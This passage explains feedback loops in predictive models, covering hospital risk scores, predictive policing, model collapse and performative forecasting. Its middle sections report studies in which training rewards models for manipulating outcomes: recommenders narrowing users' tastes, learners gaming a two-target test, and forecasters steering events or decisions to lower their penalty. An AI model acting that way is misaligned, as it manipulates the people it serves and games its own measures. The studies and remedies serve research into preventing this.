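In these examples, good treatment made a good model look bad. The opposite can happen when doctors use a forecast to decide whom not to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rates, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who benefit least.

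Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and the centre used to treat them all. Six-month survival with slow-growing tumours is 70% with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours it is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. Once the centre follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 100 more patients die within six months. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ by 40 percentage points instead of 20.

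The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast or slow growth. It has three main conditions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off, and this selects one of the two groups.
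- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment then changes. The AUROC rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Using the model does harm if that group loses a treatment that helps it or gets one that hurts it. So if a treatment helps everyone and the hospital limits it to patients with a good outlook, the other patients are harmed but the AUROC can't fall. This holds however accurate the model was on past data.

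| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | A higher AUROC means | A lower AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row and the hospital with 1,000 patients is in the last. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. They recommend the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper trial. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before they had a model, and outside changes can also affect the AUROC.

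A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% have the outcome. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. In the example with 1,000 patients, the warnings could have stayed calibrated only if the treatment had prevented nothing. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a poor sign in a model meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts. This doesn't apply to a forecast of how many beds a ward will need, which should stay calibrated if staff use it only to prepare the beds.

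Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires 10%, so it withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance at 0%. The loop in the earlier example corrected itself because patients deteriorated again once the warnings stopped, but this one doesn't, because none of these transplant patients receives ECMO. If the treatment improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will never show it.

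### Patrols that produce their own records

Police records have the same gap, because officers discover crime only where they go. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Their main example, PredPol, treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate in its area.

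Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in the first area and a black ball for every one in the second. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and the ball is then put back. If the officer finds a crime there, one more ball of the same colour goes in.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a split that depends on the starting records and on chance in the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the officer eventually goes to the second area practically every day. With equal patrols, the second area produces 11 records for every 10 from the first, so it gets more patrols, which produce more records. If a department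 started with equal patrols and divided them in proportion to only the latest records, the ratio of patrols in the second area to those in the first would grow by a tenth at each update, and the second area would have 91% of them after 24 updates.

Ensign and colleagues then used data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most past incidents. They estimated about 3.69 drug offences a day in one and 2.82 in the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area, but in the simulation they ended up there 100% of the time. The urn lost 1% of its balls at random in each round, to imitate a model that discounts old data. The result was similar without this loss, so changing how quickly the model discounts old data does not fix the problem.

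Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so including them reduces the feedback. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct share but still too high. But residents don't report all crime equally. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of simulated crime in Bogotá in which models that used only victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. Arrests are also a poor measure of offending, especially for offences that police discover by stopping and searching people, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

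Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more records from areas with more patrols. If patrols spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the program keeps a random 10% of the crimes discovered in A and 90% of those discovered in B. The extra patrols and the extra discarding cancel out, so the remaining records are in proportion to the true crime rates. Weighting each record by one over its area's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding any. The correction changes only the data fed into the software. In the team's simulations, it brought both the urn and PredPol to roughly the right split, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

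The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search twice as many people per hour in one area, its crime rate will still look too high. The correction also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, and it has no data to adjust in an area that gets no patrols.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The software was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, so which neighbourhoods the feedback loop affects depends on the city and its starting records. They also cite a field trial in Los Angeles, where the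 racial makeup of arrests didn't differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. That trial didn't test whether patrols become concentrated over years of use.

### Training on model-generated text

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when their training data include text written by earlier models. Even in Hardt's idealised calculation, a model trained only on its predecessor's output keeps all of the predecessor's errors. Real training uses a limited sample, so some content also disappears by chance. A phrase that occurs in one sentence in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 sentences, and a model that never sees the phrase is unlikely to produce it in text used to train the next model. Hardt cites several papers in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost part of the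 range of the original data or degenerated in other ways, a failure known as *model collapse*. Hardt also cites papers in which real data kept the process stable.

The share of fresh human text can shrink over time without causing collapse if it shrinks slowly enough. In Hardt's calculation, the model still approaches human writing when the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the model's initial distance from human writing remains permanently.

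Keeping the original human text in the training data also stops rare phrases from vanishing. As in the hospital, the oldest records may be the most valuable, and a rule that discounts data by age alone removes them first. Developers should therefore decide what to keep by who wrote it, which requires labels showing where each text came from.

### Comparing the remedies

The hospital with 1,000 patients wants to know how many of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment. The true number is 60.

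| Remedy | What it tells the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log scores and treatments | 10 deteriorated, and all 100 had treatment | It gives no figure for patients without treatment |
| Hide the score for some patients at random | About 60%, from a small group | Some of those patients come to harm |
| Estimate the effect of treatment | 60, if the estimate is right | Unrecorded differences between patients bias it |
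| Update only on unaffected records | 60, from the period before the model | Those records go out of date |

#### Logging

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence decisions, since most other remedies depend on this information. The log should include which version of the model produced the score, whether anyone saw it, what treatment followed and when. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the log also helps to interpret poor accuracy. A high rate of apparent false alarms could be a sign of success if staff nearly always acted on the warnings, but it probably means the model is wrong if they ignored them.

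Adding treatment to the model as an input can make treatment look harmful, because doctors treat the sickest people. Ansari and colleagues warn that this often happens in ordinary prediction models. In the example, 10% of treated patients deteriorated and only 2% of untreated ones did, so a simple model with treatment as its only input would make treatment appear to increase the risk of deterioration fivefold.

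#### A group without the model

Withholding scores from a random group, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proposed, can harm patients. In the example, if the hospital hides the score for a tenth of its patients, about ten of the 1,000 are patients the model would have flagged. Five of those ten deteriorate unnecessarily if doctors don't spot the danger themselves. Ten patients also give a poor estimate of the risk, with a typical error of 15 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 96 such patients and up to 48 preventable deteriorations. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding scores becomes harder to justify once the scores are part of standard care.

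Withholding forecasts does much less harm when the model only prevents a minor inconvenience. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers alerts that advise doctors not to order a blood test because the model can already predict the result. When doctors follow the advice, there is no result to check the prediction against. Which alerts they follow probably depends on things about the patient that nobody records, so the missing results are hard to correct for. The paper proposes deciding at random which alerts doctors see, which leads to some unnecessary blood tests. If the hospital hides one alert in five, it can count each result from those cases five times.

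Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that give the model to randomly chosen wards, hospitals or doctors and compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Such a trial tests whether the model helps, which is more important than its accuracy, and changes in accuracy can't distort the result. But a trial can take years, and the patients and the model may change in that time, so a hospital can't run a new one for every update.

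#### Estimating what would have happened

When a hospital can't withhold scores, it can try to calculate the missing outcomes. Ansari and colleagues correct the share of warnings that prove right with the formula

corrected share = observed share − E/A

where A is the share of patients whom the model flags and E is the change that the model caused in the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the example, the treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by 50 percentage points and a tenth of all patients receive it because of the model, so E is −5 points. The corrected share is 10% + 5%/0.1 = 60%, as it should be. If some patients already received the treatment before the model arrived, the hospital subtracts the effect it had on them.

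In simulations where the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share was off by about 65% of its true value, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. Ansari and colleagues knew the effect of treatment because they had simulated the patients. A real hospital has to estimate it from a trial or from records in which treated and untreated patients are comparable. If it estimated the effect at 40 percentage points instead of 50, the corrected share would be 50% instead of 60%. Records from after deployment may not help, because when staff treat every flagged patient, there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with. The formula also assumes that the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affects care only through its warnings.

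Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which the model predicts a patient's risk under each treatment option, such as 60% without treatment and 10% with it. Because the model separates these two risks, retraining it on treated patients doesn't erase the danger from its predictions. It is also more useful to doctors, who need to know how much a treatment would help. It requires the same kind of evidence about treatment effects as the simpler version, but in more detail, so it suits treatments that large trials have already studied.

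#### Using only unaffected records

The simplest remedy is to retrain only on patients whose care the model can't have influenced. Records from before deployment can be used until a change unrelated to the model makes them obsolete. Records from hospitals that don't use the model are newer, but those hospitals' patients may differ.

Records of unflagged patients stay usable if the model affects care only through its warnings. In the example, 2% of these patients deteriorate with or without the model. The hospital can't learn anything about the 60% from this rate, but can use it for monitoring. If the rate rises to 4%, the model's success with flagged patients can't be the cause, and the hospital has good reason to look for an external change. A drift alarm based on unflagged patients would be much safer than one based on overall accuracy.

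Most hospitals should start the treatment log on the first day of deployment, keep earlier records at full weight until there is evidence that they are out of date, and have someone check the log before retraining the model in response to a fall in accuracy. If the model then needs new estimates for high-risk patients, withholding scores for a small group is justified only if the treatment is mild or its benefit is in doubt. If the treatment clearly saves lives, the hospital should rely on trial evidence about its effect and accept a less certain estimate.

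## Checking whether training rewards influence over the outcome

In the hospital examples, the models changed their own records by accident. Retraining fitted the model to whatever records came in, and a version that changed them had no advantage over one that didn't. Some training methods do give such an advantage. In the fig shop, retraining settles at a forecast of 20 boxes, although a forecast of 16 has a lower error because sales from a smaller display vary less. Suppose a chain gives each shop a slightly different fixed forecast, and every month replaces the least accurate forecasts with copies of the most accurate. Forecasts near 16 spread through the chain, the displays shrink without anyone deciding to shrink them, and each shop ends up selling two fewer boxes a day.

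### Better prediction or a more predictable world

*Performative Power* (2022) describes the two ways of lowering error as learning a model that fits people as they are and steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives an upper limit on the gain from steering that is proportional to a firm's power over the people it makes predictions about, and notes that competition reduces this power. In theory, two platforms that are perfect substitutes have no such power. A grocer with a supermarket across the road therefore has less to gain from steering than a video platform without rivals.

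Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would lead a model to improve its performance by influencing the outcome. They say an incentive is present whenever a behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the error measure stays the same.

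A system can have an incentive to influence the outcome without intending to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that if a system is trained to maximise a reward, the objective favours influence and the optimisation succeeds, the system will exert influence even when it isn't aiming to.

### The two-target test

Krueger and colleagues' first test is a forecasting problem with no inputs. At every step the learner guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

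Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Guessing 0.51 for the second raises the error on that number from 1 to 1.26 but removes the error on the first from then on, so the total falls to 1.26. A learner passes the test if it does not make this improvement.

Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, passed this check. The current error on the second number is smallest when the guess is zero, so the adjustments pull the guess towards zero on average. A higher guess would reduce the error on the other number one step later, but the adjustments ignore that benefit.

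The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, measures their performance after a set number of steps, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test. If noise pushes one learner's guess above 0.5, its total error is lower at the next comparison, and the outer loop copies it. Larger populations contain more of these outliers, and more frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

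In a second test, a learner played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting gains the learner half a point immediately but loses it one point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should have defected. They defected without an outer loop, but they often cooperated when trained with population-based training and large populations.

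This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher score when the learners are compared. The same correlation can lead a learner to cooperate even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning, a standard method that averages the past rewards of each move, learned to cooperate most of the time. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and with an ordinary start Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, a builder can't assume that a training procedure is safe just because it has no outer loop.

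### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that guesses above 0.5 then makes the next number easier to guess for the learner that replaces it, but gains nothing itself. There must be more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons of the learners. Otherwise, a learner could return to a copy it had already changed before the next comparison.

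Rotation reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was the game with ten learners and a comparison after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Rotation can only remove a benefit that arrives later. In the fig shop, a small forecast makes the same day's sales easier to predict, so moving the forecasts from shop to shop would not remove that benefit. A builder needs to know how quickly forecasts affect outcomes before relying on rotation.

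### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click on and chooses the top article. Seeing a topic there makes that type of user more interested in it, and users who like the top article visit more often. The network's accuracy can therefore rise because it learns users' tastes, because those tastes narrow, or because users with predictable tastes make up more of the visits.

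Population-based training with 20 networks and a comparison every ten steps raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

Part of this is a side effect of accuracy, because a network that predicts what people like shows them more of it. Comparing networks with equal accuracy is therefore more informative. In that comparison, users changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly accurate networks could benefit from changing their users.

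Rotation failed here, with no significant effect on the drift in networks with the outer loop. It mainly slowed learning in networks without the loop. The copies of the site start with the same users but diverge, so each rotation gives a network users whose tastes it hasn't learned.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation 100 times and found that rotation slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift than before. They also point out that a learner returns to each copy after a full rotation, so rotation weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

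In their alternative, the outer loop scores each network by how many clicks it would have received if users' tastes had developed without it, for example if those tastes had stayed as they were at the start. Narrowing people's tastes then doesn't raise a network's score. This reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

The same idea would work in the fig shop. If the chain scores every forecast as though daily sales always had a standard deviation of 5 boxes, a forecast of 16 has an error of 2² + 25 = 29 and a forecast of 20 has an error of 25, so 20 scores better. But the chain has to know what the spread would have been. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in general, experiments can't determine effects of this kind over several steps without further assumptions. The researchers could calculate these effects because they had written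 the simulation.

Users' tastes still drifted after the incentive was removed. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. A builder who finds no incentive still has to measure the feedback, with experiments like those described earlier.

### Keeping live results out of training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter rule, under which the effects of using a forecast never reward or select the model that made it. Training and the choice between saved versions of the model both use a fixed dataset. They warn that choosing versions by their error after deployment would favor those that steer the world. The model may still predict what its own forecasts would cause.

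Their work is a formal argument about a design that nobody has yet built in full. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary feedback. It removes the reward for changing the patients, but outcomes that follow from a forecast can still enter the dataset for a later training run as plain observations. That alone was enough to cause the hospital's feedback loop, in which the model mistakenly learned from patients it had already changed.

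### Why honest scoring stops working

For a yes-or-no event, a *scoring rule* computes a score from the forecast probability and the outcome. The rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who can't affect the event expects the best score only by reporting the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

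Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and so does reporting 0.5. For a true probability q, the expected penalty is

q(1−q) + (p−q)².

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest at q = 0.5. The second is the penalty added by a wrong report, which honesty reduces to zero. A rain forecast can't change the first term because it doesn't affect whether it rains. But if a forecast moves q, the forecaster can also lower the total penalty by making the event more certain.

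Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the true probability becomes

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that publishing them produces exactly that probability.

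| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster could honestly publish either a 60% or a 90% chance of a run, but 90% scores much better and makes a run more likely. Announcing that a run is certain scores best, even though that forecast is inaccurate because the bank still survives 5.4% of the time.

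The size of the distortion depends on β, the feedback strength. With the Brier score, if the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it differs from the true probability by

p − q = β(p − 0.5).

If β is 0.2 and the best-scoring report is 90%, the event's actual chance is 82%. When β is positive, reports move away from 50%, even if the feedback is weak. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some situations of this kind, including some with only one honest forecast.

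For events with two possible outcomes, they show that a specially designed rule can make the error as small as desired. Such a rule is impractical because it has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. It can also still give one self-fulfilling forecast a better expected score than another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as desired.

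Ordinary retraining avoids the problem because it treats the latest outcomes as given and fits the forecast to them. In the bank example, it would move any first forecast below 60% towards 10% and any above 60% towards 90%, so the result depends on the newspaper's first forecast rather than on which forecast scores better. This is safer than rewarding the extreme forecast, but it wouldn't help a bank whose newspaper started at 65%.

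### Conditional, competing and sealed forecasts

Researchers have proposed several ways of collecting forecasts so that influence no longer improves the score.

| Repair | What it relies on | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the outcome separately for each possible action | The forecast affects the outcome only through the action | The forecaster can still steer the choice of action |
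| Score competing forecasters against each other | The same, and forecasters who share the same information | Forecasters who know different things |
| Score only forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome | No leaks, and decisions that can go ahead without a forecast | What happens when people do see the forecast |
| Subtract the event's own uncertainty from the penalty | An unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the true probability | Most one-off events |

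#### Forecasts for each action

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the wave and a wave always comes without it. No single forecast can then be right, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. These two forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides, provided that they affect the outcome only through that decision. If they also frighten people into staying at home on their own, the forecaster needs to include that behaviour in the conditions.

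The forecaster may still have a reason to steer the decision. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which fits the fig shop. The grocer wants to sell out and can set up a tasting stand, with a 50% chance of success, or cut the price, with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the grocer chooses the stand and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the stand has only a 20% chance, the grocer cuts the price and the penalty drops to 0.19, because failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The false 20% never costs anything, since the grocer doesn't try the stand. (The original example uses a logarithmic score, with the same result.)

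The grocer could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But that means sometimes taking an action that looks bad, which a hospital couldn't justify. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out can also work, but someone has to specify exactly how good each outcome is.

#### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the average of the others. If the grocer cuts the price, the outcome becomes easier for every forecaster to predict, so none of them gains. For each action, the grocer believes the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster says 20% for the tasting stand, another can honestly say 50%. The grocer then sets up the stand, and the honest forecaster wins with an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other.

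In an equilibrium, no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the grocer picks the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that.

Hudson also tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training was designed to let the networks improve their scores by affecting the decision. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Adding competition also removed most of the steering from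 networks that had already learned to steer the decision.

#### Sealed forecasts and repeated outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues note that in most earlier work on AI forecasters, researchers tried to avoid influence altogether by asking for predictions about worlds the forecast can't affect. One way is to seal some forecasts at random until the outcome is known and score only those. Training would then not reward the newspaper's forecaster for encouraging a bank run. But the forecast would describe what happens when nobody reads it. If a sealed forecast of 20% is right, publishing it lowers the chance of a run to about 16%. Sealing also means that someone has to decide without a forecast, as happens when risk scores are withheld from patients.

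A simpler alternative is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a project that kept its COVID-19 forecasts short-term because new public health measures would hardly affect case numbers so soon.

The last repair in the table, also from Boeken and colleagues, aims to remove q(1−q) from the penalty and leave only (p−q)², so that making the event more predictable doesn't lower the penalty. q is unknown, but if the same forecast produces two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p−q)² on average. A chain could calculate this from pairs of similar shops that received the same forecast, but a bank has only one run to observe.

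### Scoring rules as rewards for language models

In 2026, two groups used scoring rules to train language models to forecast news events. Both sampled several answers to each question and reinforced those that scored above the average for that question.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with five different strictly proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026. All five versions did better than the untrained model on 965 held-out questions. The version trained on the Brier score was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best-calibrated probabilities. The researchers trained each version only once in the main comparison, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

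Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search for news as well as to forecast. It worked through 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket at several dates each, with access only to articles published by that date. Training reduced its Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. (These questions could have many outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with the bank's.)

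Ye and colleagues also found that the training method can distort forecasts under a proper scoring rule, even when the forecasts don't affect the outcome. A common version of the method divides the scores for each group of answers by their standard deviation. If scores vary twice as much when an event happens as when it doesn't, this halves the relative weight of the cases in which it happens. With a large group of answers, training would then push the forecast for an event with a true probability of 70% towards 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or about 54%. Both research teams left out the division for this reason.

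Neither project's forecasts could have affected the training outcomes, because the events were already over and the researchers replayed the information available beforehand. Training therefore couldn't reward a model for steering events to make them more predictable. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise. One is that a model trained only on history might generalise badly after release, when people read its forecasts and the forecasts have effects. The others are models that search for the forecast with the best expected score, selection through an outer loop or market competition, and future training methods that don't rely on gradients.

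Picking the top-scoring forecaster can distort forecasts even when the forecasts cannot influence events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of questions whose answers mostly depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a better chance of coming first than one that reports its real uncertainty. A builder who keeps only the top performer may therefore select for overconfidence.

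### Evidence from systems in use

The evidence that training can reward steering the outcome comes from mathematics and artificial problems. Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules for how users changed, and Hudson built the effect on decisions into the training. None of these studies observed a deployed forecaster that had learned to make its target more predictable. There is evidence of influence in real systems. On the Japanese fashion site, for example, an item's position changed how often people clicked on it. But the site placed items at random, so training hadn't favoured the effect.

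The problem could naturally appear in live prediction markets. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that published forecasts can influence market outcomes. But *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent trading on a real Polymarket account, calls large-scale training on live markets infeasible because every experimental trade costs real money and each market takes days to settle. For now, training on replayed events is therefore easier as well as safer.

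Selection on live results doesn't require training on that scale. A company that tests two versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeps the more accurate one has carried out one round of an outer loop. The builder should list every point at which results from live use determine which version is kept, including choices that staff make by hand. The builder can then simulate each step with an artificial opportunity for influence, like the one in the two-target test, or run the real system with and without the step and compare how much people change at the same accuracy. If people change more with the step, it is probably rewarding influence.

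## Stating and testing how reliable the forecasts are

Even a model whose training doesn't reward influencing the outcome can be badly wrong after a structural break. A grocer deciding how much spare stock to order therefore needs a range as well as a single forecast, and some evidence that the range will still be reliable when customers change their habits.

### Ranges that adjust after each miss

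The simplest range comes from the model's own past errors. If 90 of the last 100 forecasts were within 16 punnets of demand, the grocer can turn a forecast of 100 into a 90% range of 84 to 116. Statisticians call this *conformal prediction*. It works with any forecasting model because it needs only the errors, but it assumes future errors will resemble past ones, which may not hold after a break. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) reports that when Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021, a 90% range fixed beforehand covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

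Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the width after every outcome. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), keeps a working miss rate αₜ. It starts at the target α and then follows the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the size of the steps. The next range is wide enough to include a share 1−αₜ of the past errors, so a lower αₜ gives a wider range. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.018 and a covered outcome raises it by 0.002. It takes nine covered outcomes to offset one miss, so αₜ can hold steady only if the range misses one outcome in ten.

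Suppose the grocer has a record of 1,000 errors, none above 35 punnets. Demand then falls by 60 while the forecast stays the same. Demand is outside the range every day, and αₜ drops from 0.1 to −0.008 in six days. When αₜ is below zero, the range must be unlimited, so for the next four days it gives the grocer no information about demand. By the time αₜ is back at zero, the record contains ten errors of about 60, and the range is wide enough to include them.

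The unlimited ranges are also the reason the method can promise anything about the long run. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(ηT), with t = T.

When αₜ is below 0, the next outcome is sure to be covered, so αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the range is empty, so the next outcome is sure to be a miss and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −η and 1+η. Over 1,000 steps, the average miss rate can differ from the target by at most (0.9 + 0.02)/(0.02 × 1,000) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, for any data. That limit applies when the ranges are too wide. When they are too narrow, αₜ can fall by only 0.12, so the miss rate can't exceed 10.6%.

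| η | Misses in a row before the range is unlimited | Guaranteed distance from the target over 1,000 steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 18.1 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.9 |

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI with η = 0.005 by forecasting the volatility of 12 stocks and checking coverage over moving periods of about two years. Ranges with a fixed miss rate failed clearly on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI did well on all 12. However, a two-year average can't show whether the range was useful in a particular week of the crisis.

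### How useless ranges can reach the target

A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage without using any data. On nine days in ten, chosen at random, it states that strawberry demand could be any number, and on the others it gives an empty range. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this method as a benchmark. A grocer might want 90% coverage guaranteed for each exact combination of temperature and price, however customers behave. When such conditions vary continuously, any method that guarantees this must be as uninformative as the benchmark. Practical methods therefore guarantee coverage only on average, so their ranges can be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones.

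ACI often gives unlimited ranges unnecessarily. In one simulation in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), it did so 562 times with η = 0.05. A version with η = 0.01 gave a limited range that missed the outcome in only 53 of those cases. Even when the range is limited, its width tends to swing up and down, because each success narrows the range until it misses. In *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026) steady the width by pulling it back towards one based on recent errors. This gave narrower ranges in most of their tests on three simulated and five real datasets, with coverage still close to the target. But their guarantee is weaker than ACI's, because in the worst case the miss rate can stay off target however long the method runs.

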